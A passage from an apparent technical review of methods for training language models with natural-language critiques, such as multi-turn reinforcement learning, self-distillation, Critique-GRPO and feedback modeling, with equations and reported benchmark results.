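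These gains seem to come largely from the model giving more varied answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, which helps on the first attempt but hurts on the second. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two independent attempts will both give it 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues looked at the problems that a model trained on single answers failed to solve in five turns, and found that it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of them. Training over several turns discourages this because an answer that has already failed never earns the reward. The researchers also designed a penalty for repeated answers.

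Song and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO over two turns, once with full critiques and once with only a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Accuracy over the two turns was higher with full critiques on both a logic puzzle and a mathematics test. But a good critique also helps a model that hasn't been trained to use one, so this result doesn't show that the training made the model better at using critiques.

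### Results on mathematics

Cook and colleagues tested their models on 500 Omni-MATH problems held out from training. They again used a critic with access to the solution and measured the share of problems solved by each turn.

Training over four turns gave about the same accuracy on the first attempt as training on single answers. After that, the model trained on conversations pulled ahead, and its lead grew with every turn. It kept improving through all ten turns of the test, although its training conversations were limited to four. Klissarov and colleagues saw the same pattern with Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH. Supervised training on correct solutions and reinforcement learning on single answers both matched RL2F's gain on first attempts, but both fell behind it once the critic gave feedback.

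The conversational model's lead evidently doesn't come from the number of answers sampled in training. Eight conversations of up to four turns contain as many as 32 answers, so Cook and colleagues gave one single-answer model a group of 32 instead of 8. That model also did about as well as the conversational model on the first attempt and fell behind on later turns. The match is imperfect because the conversations contain more tokens per sample.

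They also compared reinforcement learning with a procedure that takes less compute. In this procedure, the untrained policy holds many conversations with the critic, a filter keeps those that end in a correct answer, and supervised training teaches the policy to imitate its own turns in them. Reinforcement learning did much better on the test problems. Extending the imitated conversations from four turns to ten made little difference.

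Cook and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has generalised better than imitation in many other studies. The set-up suggests more specific reasons. Filtering discards every failed conversation, so the policy never learns which reactions to a critique to avoid. The policy also learns to copy the wrong attempts in the conversations that remain. Those conversations come from the policy before training, while GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the policy improves.

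Neither paper's baselines include a policy trained over several turns with an empty message in place of the critique. This is a serious gap given the results of Liu and colleagues. Part of the lead over single-answer reinforcement learning may exist because that training makes a model repeat itself, which would hold it back on later turns whatever the critic wrote. Retrying alone also helps on these problems. When Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, let untrained models make up to ten attempts at Omni-MATH problems without a critique, accuracy rose by 20.7 points on average. The widening lead therefore shows that training on conversations makes a model better at them, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement depends on reading the critiques.

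Gemma 3 12B answers without reasoning at length first. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often criticise and revise their own work in the process. This might make training on critiques redundant. Klissarov and colleagues tested this possibility on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained it on a private set of mathematics problems harder than those in Omni-MATH and tested it on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class.

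Over three turns with a critic, the trained Flash model nearly matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning on single answers improved Flash only slightly. Pro didn't get the special training that Flash did, and the critic knew the solution, so the result doesn't mean that Flash became as good as Pro at math when working alone.

The result suggests that skill at revising is partly separate from skill at solving, and the researchers' tests of models without this training support this. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of HardMath2 problems on the first attempt, but GPT-5 improved more in later turns. Both papers also report that the improvement extends to coding and other tasks absent from training.

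### The repeated answer and in-context plasticity

Klissarov and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's conversations before and after training to explain the gains. In their main example, the model has to work out how the solution of a nonlinear differential equation behaves as $z = x - t$ becomes very large. The correct answer is $1 + 1/\sqrt{z}$, which approaches 1. On the first attempt, both versions of the model answered $-1/z$, which approaches 0.

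The critic told the untrained model that it had probably gone wrong by assuming that the solution was small for large $z$. The model considered this in its reasoning, wrote "I think I should stick with my answer", and gave $-1/z$ again. After a second critique, it gave the same answer a third time, with no reasoning. The trained model received much the same first critique and then looked for solutions that settle at a nonzero value. Its second answer, $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, was also wrong. The critic then told it to reconsider the form it had assumed for the solution, and its third answer was correct.

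The researchers suggest that the untrained model may behave this way because it lacks *in-context plasticity*. Plasticity is a neural network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information. Researchers usually study it in the weights, since networks can lose the ability to learn new things after long training. In-context plasticity is the same ability when the new information is in the prompt and the weights stay fixed.

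Only the first exchange in this example is a fair comparison. In it, both versions of the model gave the same wrong answer and read nearly equivalent comments. In the second, the critic advised the untrained model to add a term whose second derivative is $2/z^3$. The only such term that approaches zero for large $z$ is $1/z$, and adding it to $-1/z$ leaves zero, so following the advice would not have helped.

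Another of the three published pairs has a similar flaw. Both versions began with the same wrong formula, but the critic identified the wrong term for the trained model, while its first comment to the untrained model mostly confirmed the correct steps. A critic that writes a new comment each time will sometimes favour one version by chance. The case for greater plasticity currently rests on selected transcripts. Giving both versions identical critiques on many problems would measure it properly.

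In the remaining pair, the trained model checked the critic's objection instead of simply complying. The critic objected to one term in the model's equation, and the model first wrote that the term seemed correct. It then tried a different scaling of the variables, found that the term dropped out, and concluded that the critic was right. On the same problem, the untrained model wrote that the critic's remarks seemed contradictory and returned to its earlier solution.

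Repetition may also come from copying text in the prompt rather than from resistance to correction. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models that use software tools became more likely to write exactly the same call after a failed call and its error message entered the transcript. When a model chose its most probable output, it reproduced the failed call token for token on 19% of the test items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text in the prompt, and the content of the error message mattered little. The untrained Flash model's third answer, which it gave without reasoning, would fit this kind of copying.

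Overconfidence is a less promising explanation. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five-digit multiplication, where word meanings can't interfere. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not improve less over later rounds of feedback.

What RL2F teaches depends on why the untrained model fails to revise well. If it mainly copies its earlier answer, training could help by breaking that habit, and the benefit would also appear after a message with no specific feedback, such as "try again". If it reads the critique but fails to act on it, training has to improve how it reads and uses the critique. The transcripts contain signs of both problems. Klissarov and colleagues also caution that training a model to be more responsive to comments might make it too ready to agree with them.

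### Training the model to ask questions

In the conversations described so far, the policy submits answers and the critic determines what feedback it gets. A person learning from a teacher would also ask questions. The policy can too, because a turn can contain any text, but Cook and colleagues found that it was slow to discover this strategy.

The reward helps explain why, because a question uses up a turn that could have held an answer, and a wrong answer gets a critique anyway. Suppose that two turns remain, that an answer now has a 10% chance of being right, and that an answer after the resulting critique has a 30% chance. With a discount of 0.7, answering now has an expected reward of $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.7 \times 0.30$, or about 0.29. Asking a question first has a higher expected reward only if the reply raises the next answer's chance of success above 41%. An untrained model's questions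 will seldom help that much, so early in training the reward tends to discourage the practice that might improve them.

Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called *Q-priming*. It starts with ordinary conversations between the policy and the critic. If the policy gives a wrong answer on turn $n$, a program replaces it with a question with probability $0.75^n$. The probability is 75% on the first turn, 56% on the second and 42% on the third, so questions tend to come early, when the policy still has time to use the replies.

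To make the questions useful, the researchers show the policy its earlier attempt and the critic's private information, such as the reference solution, then prompt it to write an informative question. Supervised training then teaches the policy to produce such questions without that information. This method uses privileged information to improve the policy's questions instead of the critic's comments. However, a question written with access to the solution may depend on insight that the policy lacks without it.

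The test compared two models that were both trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. Only one model's supervised conversations contained inserted questions. That model kept asking questions throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved more Omni-MATH problems during a conversation than the other model. Reinforcement learning could have removed the habit but didn't, so the questions were presumably a good use of turns.

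On problems whose details arrive a little at a time, the model also asked for clarification more than five times as often after Q-priming and reinforcement learning as it had before either. Cook and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on conversations without Q-priming also makes the model ask more questions, but the increase is much smaller.

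## Using critiques in training so the model does better without a critic

Training over several turns teaches a policy to revise, but it often leaves the first attempt no better than ordinary training does. After two-turn GRPO on the shortest-path task, Song and colleagues' small Llama model scored 83.6% on the second turn and only 38.4% on the first. Rewarding a good revision raises $\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, the probability of that revision given a prompt that contains a failed attempt and a critique, but a user who asks the question supplies only $x_0$. The objective doesn't require the improvement to carry over to first attempts, though some of it can because both prompts run through the same weights, and on the matrix puzzle nearly all of it did.

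Researchers have tried three remedies. One trains the policy to produce its good revisions as first attempts. Another trains it to predict what the critic will write. The third trains it on prompts that include feedback describing the answer that follows, so that a user can later ask for an answer that would earn praise.

### Teaching revisions as first attempts

Imitation learning from language feedback already trained a model to produce the chosen revisions without a critique in its prompt. Song and colleagues turned this idea into a reinforcement learning method they call self-distillation. Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Here the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the critique in its prompt.

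After the usual exchange of attempt, critique and revision, the update changes the probability of the revision $y_1$ given the original prompt $x_0$ alone. For this to work, the revision has to read like a first attempt, so the revision prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or the earlier answer. Otherwise the policy might learn to begin its first attempts by mentioning corrections that never happened.

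A mathematical difficulty arises because the revision came from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$, while the goal is to improve $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$. The standard correction is an importance weight. If $q_0$ is the probability of a revision given the original prompt, and $q_1$ is its probability given the prompt with the critique, the weight is $q_0/q_1$. The weighted average reward of the revisions then equals the expected reward of first attempts:

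$$J_{\text{SingleTurn}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q_0}{q_1}\, R(x_0, y_1)\right]$$

Suppose a problem has a single right answer, which the policy gives 2% of the time unaided and 80% of the time after a critique. Each correct revision then has a weight of 0.02/0.80 = 0.025. The weighted success rate of revisions is 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.02, the same as the success rate of first attempts. The correction is unbiased, but it also cancels the critic's help, because the extra successes count for proportionally less.

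The weights also become unusable when answers are long, because the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. Song and colleagues measured the ratio on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its logarithm averaged 0.13 per token but 142 over a whole answer, which corresponds to a ratio of about $10^{62}$. Almost every sampled answer would have practically no effect on training, and a very rare one would outweigh all the others.

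Limiting the weights to a narrow range still left training unstable, so the researchers dropped them. The self-distillation update for a group of $N$ revisions is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

This update is biased because it no longer follows the gradient of first-attempt accuracy. The bias is useful in the example, though, because every correct revision now counts in full, making the push towards the right answer 40 times as strong as with the exact correction.

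### Choosing the baseline

The usual GRPO baseline would be the average reward of the revisions. This works badly when the critic is good, because the revisions in a group are often all correct, which makes every advantage zero. If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight are correct in about 66% of groups ($0.95^8$). The policy learns nothing from these groups, even if most of its first attempts were wrong, and they become more common as the critic improves.

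Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts:

$$A_i = r_1^i - \bar r_0$$

Here $r_1^i$ is the reward of revision $i$, and $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the group's first attempts. If 30% of the first attempts were right, a correct revision has an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one has −0.3. The advantage of a correct revision shrinks to zero as first attempts become reliable, so the policy gradually stops imitating correct revisions. If every first attempt at a problem failed, correct revisions get +1 and wrong ones get 0, so the method only imitates the correct revisions.

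The researchers prove that this baseline introduces no bias as long as the importance weights are present. Without the weights, the proof doesn't apply, and the baseline affects the direction of the update as well as its noise. If 95% of revisions are right and the baseline is 0.3, the average advantage is +0.65, so the update mostly pulls the policy towards its own revisions. If the baseline were instead the revisions' own average, the mean advantage would always be zero, and the update could only favour some revisions over others. The biased version is better suited to making first attempts resemble revisions, which is the aim here.

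Another option is to compare each revision with the attempt it revised. According to Song and colleagues, this is usually noisier, and it gives no credit to a good revision when the first attempt was also right. In their tests on a logic puzzle and competition mathematics, comparing revisions with the first-attempt average worked better than comparing them with the revision average, and both worked better than imitating only the correct revisions. The full method also continues ordinary GRPO on both turns, with a weight of 0.1.

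### Adding revisions to a GRPO group

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, developed a related method called Critique-GRPO. They started from the problems that ordinary GRPO leaves unsolved. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of its training questions. The model corrected its answer on 7% of those questions when told only that it was wrong, and on 55% when given a step-by-step critique. Oddly, telling it the correct final answer as well as that it was wrong did no better than telling it only that it was wrong.

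They also offer a theoretical reason why critiques help a model find answers that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options at each. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try on the order of $S^L$ combinations. If a critique always identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, which takes about $S \times L$ tries. For ten steps with five options each, that is 50 tries instead of almost 10 million. The calculation assumes a perfect critic and a learner with no sense of which steps are plausible, so it greatly exaggerates the difference for a real model.

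Critique-GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy answers a question $n$ times, and a reward system scores and critiques each answer.
2. If any answer is right, training proceeds as in GRPO. If all are wrong, the policy revises each one after reading its critique.
3. The algorithm selects $k$ of the revisions, correct ones first, and adds them to the group.
4. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average over all $n + k$ answers.
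5. The update changes the probability of every answer given the original question alone.

Suppose seven attempts fail and the algorithm adds one correct revision. The average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. Ordinary GRPO would have produced no update from this question.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as penalising failed revisions, but it does so only when at least one revision succeeds and fewer than $k$ do. If $k$ or more succeed, no failed revision enters the group. If none succeeds, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. With $k = 1$, failed revisions are therefore never penalised.

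The method also changes how strongly each token of a revision counts. Where GRPO uses a ratio of new to old probability, Critique-GRPO uses $p/(p+\gamma)$ for revisions, where $p$ is the token's current probability without the critique and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Differentiating this expression gives each token a weight of

$$\frac{\gamma\, p}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

in the update. *More Than a Score* uses the same function with $\gamma = 0.1$. At that setting, a token with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.25, a nearly certain token has 0.08, and a token with a probability of 0.1% has 0.01. Training concentrates on words that the policy finds unlikely but not outlandish.

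The published objective also applies GRPO's clipping rule to this expression, which stops the update from lowering a token's probability further once the expression falls below a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a common threshold of 0.8, a failed revision would lower the probability only of tokens to which the policy already gives more than 40%, which further weakens the penalty on failures.

### Results of Critique-GRPO

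Zhang and colleagues trained models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them without a critic on eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Supervised training on correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
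| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only whether an answer is right | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The abstract's gains of 15 to 21.6 points for Qwen models are relative to untrained models. Compared with Dr. GRPO, the better of the two reward-only methods, the gains are 4.4 and 3.8 points. Over 40% of each of these smaller gains remains when the critic only states whether the answer is right, and the critique's content accounts for the rest.

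The average also gives equal weight to test sets of very different sizes. For Qwen2.5-7B, about four fifths of the gain over Dr. GRPO comes from 11 more correct answers on the 70 problems in two small contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On the other six sets, the changes range from −1.0 to +2.5 points. Critique-GRPO also beat GRPO on a small Llama model, by 5.1 points on average, so it seems to help, though how much is uncertain.

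An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B added the components one at a time, from a baseline accuracy of 42.7%. Adding one randomly chosen revision to the group raised accuracy by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and reweighting tokens added 3.1. The reweighting applies only to revisions, so its gain depends on having them, but the ablation suggests that finding a good revision is only part of the task. A revision contains some words that the policy would rarely write unaided, and ordinary updates barely change their probability.

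In another version, Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers during training and reached 68.1%, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o. So the benefit doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger critic, at least for a model that already reasons well. The abstract reports that this version gained 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024, but the results table shows a gain of 10 points, or three problems.

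Generating revisions throughout the policy's training also helps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.2% when the researchers trained it on revisions of its remaining failures only after GRPO had finished, compared with 47.1% with the combined method.

### Recommendations, agents and tool messages

*More Than a Score* applies the same approach outside mathematics, to a model that predicts a shopper's next purchase. A simulated user comments on each suggestion, for example that a reader wants less romance and more adventure, and the model suggests something else. The model is trained on both suggestions and then works without the simulated user. On phones and accessories, the right item appeared among the model's first ten suggestions 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% after reinforcement learning with scores alone.

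In the study, a control trained on the same number of suggestions without comments did worse than the full method, so the gain doesn't come simply from sampling more. Training with comments limited to whether the user liked the item improved only slightly on this control. Comments written for a different user made the results worse than no comments.

Agents often can't undo an action such as sending a message, so in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) the policy revises an action before carrying it out. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, forecasts in words how the rest of the task would go and explains whether the action is good. The policy then rewrites the action, and training makes it more likely to choose the rewritten version without the critic's help. The critic learns by comparing its forecast with a description that combines the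 actual next step and its forecast from there, so it doesn't need to see whole tasks played out. The rewritten action isn't checked against a separate score, so the result depends heavily on the critic's forecasts.

Hübotter and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* trains a policy on feedback, such as runtime errors from a program, without having it write a revision. The policy recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt with the feedback added to its context, and training moves the probabilities it gives without feedback towards these new ones. This saves the compute needed to generate a second answer, but because the rescored tokens come from the original attempt, the policy isn't trained on a complete corrected solution.

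Song and colleagues also point out that Hübotter and colleagues' method does not directly optimise a reward, whereas in their own method, RLTF (reinforcement learning from text feedback), a revision that fails the check gets no reward, however closely it follows the critique. Another difference they note is that runtime errors are available when the model is in use, so it has less need to learn to do without them. Hong and colleagues add that self-distillation methods of this kind typically need privileged information and work best when the model responds only once, as in mathematical reasoning, rather than over many turns.

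### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modeling, treats the critique itself as text to learn. After each attempt, a template asks the policy to criticise the answer, and supervised training makes the critic's actual words more likely:

$$\ell_{\text{FeeMol}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} -\log \pi\big(c_h \mid f(x_h, y_h)\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the template that combines the prompt and the answer. The policy learns this alongside ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning, and the full objective is

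$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{MultiTurn}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \ell_{\text{FeeMol}}(\pi)$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$ in the experiments. The prediction loss treats the answer as fixed text. It therefore doesn't directly make a bad answer less likely or a good one more likely, and any benefit to the answers has to come through the weights that answering and criticising share.

The main argument for the method is that it provides a training signal where successes are rare. On problems the policy seldom solves, most groups produce no reward-based update. But every attempt comes with a critique of up to 200 words, and the policy can learn from every word. To predict that an addition is wrong, for instance, the policy has to represent the error in some form, and that representation might also help it avoid the error.

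Song and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of early training. In their simplified model, reward-based updates move the weights mainly in a few directions, even when the policy succeeds. The weights barely move in other directions that may matter for the task. Predicting critiques moves them in those directions too, if the critiques are varied enough. The experiments are still the main evidence for the method, because the analysis assumes a fixed set of answers and a much simpler policy than a real language model. Its central result is also about how far the weights move, and they could move a long way without the answers improving.

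Training a model to predict critiques can reduce its accuracy if the training doesn't also include reinforcement learning. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B only to predict brief critiques from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%, which they attribute to the coarseness of the critiques. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on more detailed critiques, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 32.0% to 34.8% on their eight tests. In feedback modeling, the policy keeps practising answers through reinforcement learning while it learns to criticise them.

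### First attempts after self-distillation and feedback modeling

Song and colleagues compared their two methods with GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The table shows results for first attempts, with no critic present. Puzzle and mathematics results are percentages of correct answers, and writing results are scores out of 10 from an automatic judge. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

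| Task | Untrained | GRPO, first attempt only | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Matrix distances | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
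| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On two of the three puzzles, both methods more than double the accuracy of GRPO. Each puzzle test has 200 items, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in mathematics are much smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the two methods beat the better version of GRPO by 2.0 to 5.8 points. On AIME, the gains are less than one problem out of 30.

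Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. The same program generates the training and test puzzles, so advice to check all four directions from every cell applies equally well to the next grid. A critique on a mathematics problem often applies only to that problem. In the sum-of-cubes example, the critique even contained the answer, which doesn't help with any other problem.

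The second-turn scores support this explanation. On the puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the policy scored 28 points higher on the second turn than on the first after two-turn GRPO, and self-distillation reduced that gap to 9. By then the policy had learned most of what it could from the critic. On MATH500, with DAPO as the training set, the gap was 17 points after GRPO and 18 after self-distillation. First-turn and second-turn scores had both risen slightly, but the policy still benefited as much from a critic as before.

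Some of the gain over GRPO on first attempts may also come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from critiques as a form of feedback. The critic, Qwen3-235B, is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, and this version of GRPO gets no help from it. In two-turn GRPO, the policy reads the critiques, but only before it revises. Training the policy on solutions written by Qwen3-235B would have been a useful baseline. Song and colleagues found that self-distillation worked less well when the feedback stated only whether the answer was correct, so the critiques' content matters, whatever its source.

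Self-distillation did better than feedback modeling on the writing tasks, but feedback modeling did better on most of the puzzles and mathematics. Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the weights, scored 8.25 on stories, well above GRPO and close to the two new methods. Much of the improvement in story writing may therefore not require training the weights. On the puzzles, Feedback Descent barely improved on the untrained model.

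### From predicted critiques to self-critique

A policy that has learned to predict critiques can also write them when no critic is available. It answers the question, criticises its own answer in the critic's style, and revises. Song and colleagues tested this for up to five rounds on the truth-teller puzzle and MATH500.

They compared it with a more direct way of training self-critique, in which the policy criticises its own attempt and then revises it. The reward for the revision determines the advantage of every token in the critique, so critiques that lead to right answers become more likely. On MATH500, this produced the same improvement over the rounds as GRPO without self-critique training. Adding the prediction loss made the improvement substantially larger.

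The likely reason is that the reward for a revision is a weak guide to writing critiques. It doesn't indicate which remark helped, and the revision may have succeeded despite a bad critique. The prediction loss gives the policy an example of a good critique for each attempt. Predicting critiques made the gains larger but didn't make them continue for more rounds, and they still levelled off after a few.

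Klissarov and colleagues extended their conversational training in the same way, training the policy to predict the critic's comments as well as to answer. The critic saw the solution when writing its comments, but the policy had to predict them from the conversation alone, so it had to work out what was wrong from the attempt itself. At inference, the trained model criticised and revised its own answers without seeing the solution. More surprisingly, it outperformed a model that received comments from a critic that could see the solution.

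This is hard to explain if critiques help because of the facts they contain, since a model criticising itself can't see the solution. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an informed critic keeps the model out of the loops that biased self-criticism often causes. Alternatively, predicting critiques may have improved the answers themselves, as it did for first attempts in Song and colleagues' experiments. The model may also follow comments in its own style more readily than comments from someone else. And if a problem is scored as solved once any attempt is right, as in Klissarov and colleagues' other tests, more varied attempts would raise the score regardless of the quality of the critiques. Giving one trained model both kinds of critique on the same failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

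### Feedback as a description of the wanted answer

Luo and colleagues removed the reward from the training objective. They argue that a score discards too much, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become 0.8. Their *feedback-conditional policy* is given feedback followed by a question, and learns to produce the answer that received that feedback. If the feedback is "incoherent and incomplete", the policy learns to write the incoherent answer. After training, the prompt contains the feedback that the user's desired answer would receive, such as "accurate and clear".

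Training maximises the log-probability of each answer $y$ given the question $x$ and the feedback $c$. With enough data, the policy approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \mathcal{M}(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\mathcal{M}(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic would write $c$ about answer $y$. This is Bayes' rule. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. With that comment in the prompt, the ideal policy is right with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%.

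In practice the gain is much smaller, because the policy has to predict from the question alone which answers would receive the praise. After training on a fixed set of answers and comments from GPT-5-nano, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.8% on five mathematics tests, up from 27.0%. Supervised training on correct answers alone did better, at 30.4%.

An online stage produced most of the improvement. The policy answers questions with a favourable comment in the prompt, the critic writes a new comment on each answer, and the policy trains on the new comment. If an answer meant to earn praise is poor, the policy learns to associate it with criticism. The online stage raised accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using scores from the same critic. On three general reasoning tests, the method averaged 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

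The policy learned to match its answers to the comments. On MATH500, after the first stage of training, it was right 68.5% of the time with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with an unfavourable one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code. The same comments hardly changed the behaviour of an ordinary instruction-trained version of the model.

The method still relies partly on scores and correctness. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered both rightly and wrongly, and they used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to pick out the favourable comments. The method also makes limited use of a critique's advice. Training never pairs a faulty answer with its corrected version, so a comment on how to fix a mistake serves only as a label for the answer containing that mistake. This may be why the method only matches GRPO.

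Treating feedback as a description can also reinforce a bias towards short answers. When the favourable comments praised concise answers, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and trained on those answers. Answers kept shrinking and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length. Casual feedback was less of a problem. Comments written like an ordinary user's, such as "that looks right to me", gave an average of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments written like a professional reviewer's under the same settings.

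## Where the critiques come from and how critics are trained

Training with critiques requires many of them. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, one pass through 2,000 problems, with eight conversations per problem and up to three critiques per conversation, could require 48,000 critiques. These can come from people, stronger models, tools such as unit tests, or a copy of the policy that has privileged information. Researchers have also begun to train critics, rewarding them when the revisions that follow their critiques succeed.

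### People, stronger models and tools

Human critics can judge things that no answer key contains, such as whether a summary covers what a reader cares about, but they are slow and expensive. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) points out that they can't keep up with a model that produces outputs rapidly. It used critiques that other researchers had already collected, with 14,230 training examples for story summaries and only 253 for plans of everyday tasks. Critiques collected in advance also describe the mistakes of whichever model wrote the answers, and the model being trained may make different ones.

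Developers can use a limited supply of human critiques to train a model that writes more. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that compares two answers, explains its judgement and picks the better one. If the critic is rewarded only for its pick, it can guess correctly without writing a sound critique. The method therefore adds a bonus for critiques that resemble a person's, but only when the pick is right. A second model learns to predict the bonus for examples without a human critique. Because the bonus depends on resemblance, a critic may get no credit for finding a real error that the person missed.

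A stronger model can criticise each new answer as the policy produces it. This is often cheap; Text2Grad's annotations cost $73. But the stronger model can still be wrong when it has no answer key, and skill at solving problems only partly predicts skill at criticising. Cupiał and colleagues tested thirteen open models as both policy and critic on four tasks. When they compared two critics for the same policy, the one that solved fewer problems on its own was the better critic in roughly 30% to 41% of cases, depending on the task. On Omni-MATH, the most helpful critic for Gemma 4 31B was Qwen3.5-9B, which is less than a third of its size.

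Unit tests take little compute to run and are reliable for the cases they cover, but they don't explain why a program fails. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a written critique helps on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, solved 7.88% of the problems on its first attempt and 8.97% after reading the raw test output. When it wrote a critique based on the test output before revising, it solved 11.76%. A critique written without test results raised the rate only to 8.36%, so the larger gain required both the test results and reasoning about them.

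The critic must be capable enough to do that reasoning. In a preliminary trial, also with test results, critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score of a policy of the same size by a third, while those from the 32-billion-parameter critic raised the score of a policy of its size by half. These changes probably amount to only three and five problems, respectively, because the reported percentages are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh.

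### A critic that knows the solution

In Klissarov and colleagues' method, a copy of the policy can serve as the critic because it sees the solution, which makes its task easier than the policy's. The policy has to search for an answer, while the critic only has to find where the attempt diverges from the solution. In the sum-of-cubes example, a copy of the small Llama model that could see the correct answer, 56,841, would immediately identify 59,110 as wrong and could then look for the slip in the addition. Running the copy takes about as much compute as running the policy, though someone has to supply problems with known solutions or tests.

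A critic that knows the solution can still diagnose errors poorly. Maniparambil and colleagues' smallest model had the solution but rarely quoted a sentence near a real error. Cupiał and colleagues measured how much this information helps, using four Gemma 4 models in every combination of policy and critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over ten turns.

| Task | Critic without the answer | Critic with the answer |
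|---|---|---|
| Linguini (puzzles about language) | 15.1 | 33.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 42.8 | 47.5 |
| ARC-AGI (puzzles with coloured grids) | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 54.7 | 55.6 |

On Codeforces, the critic saw test results in both conditions, and adding a full reference solution in one of them made almost no difference. On Omni-MATH, a full solution helped no more than the final answer alone. The answer made a large difference only on Linguini, where the models solved few problems and a critic without the answer would often have had little idea what was wrong.

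Privileged information carries a different risk in self-distillation, where the policy imitates the word probabilities of a copy of itself that can see that information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, ranks the final answer as the riskiest thing to show the copy. A copy shown the answer stops expressing uncertainty, and reasoning models trained to imitate it lost up to 17% of their accuracy. A policy that only reads critiques doesn't imitate the critic's confidence in this way.

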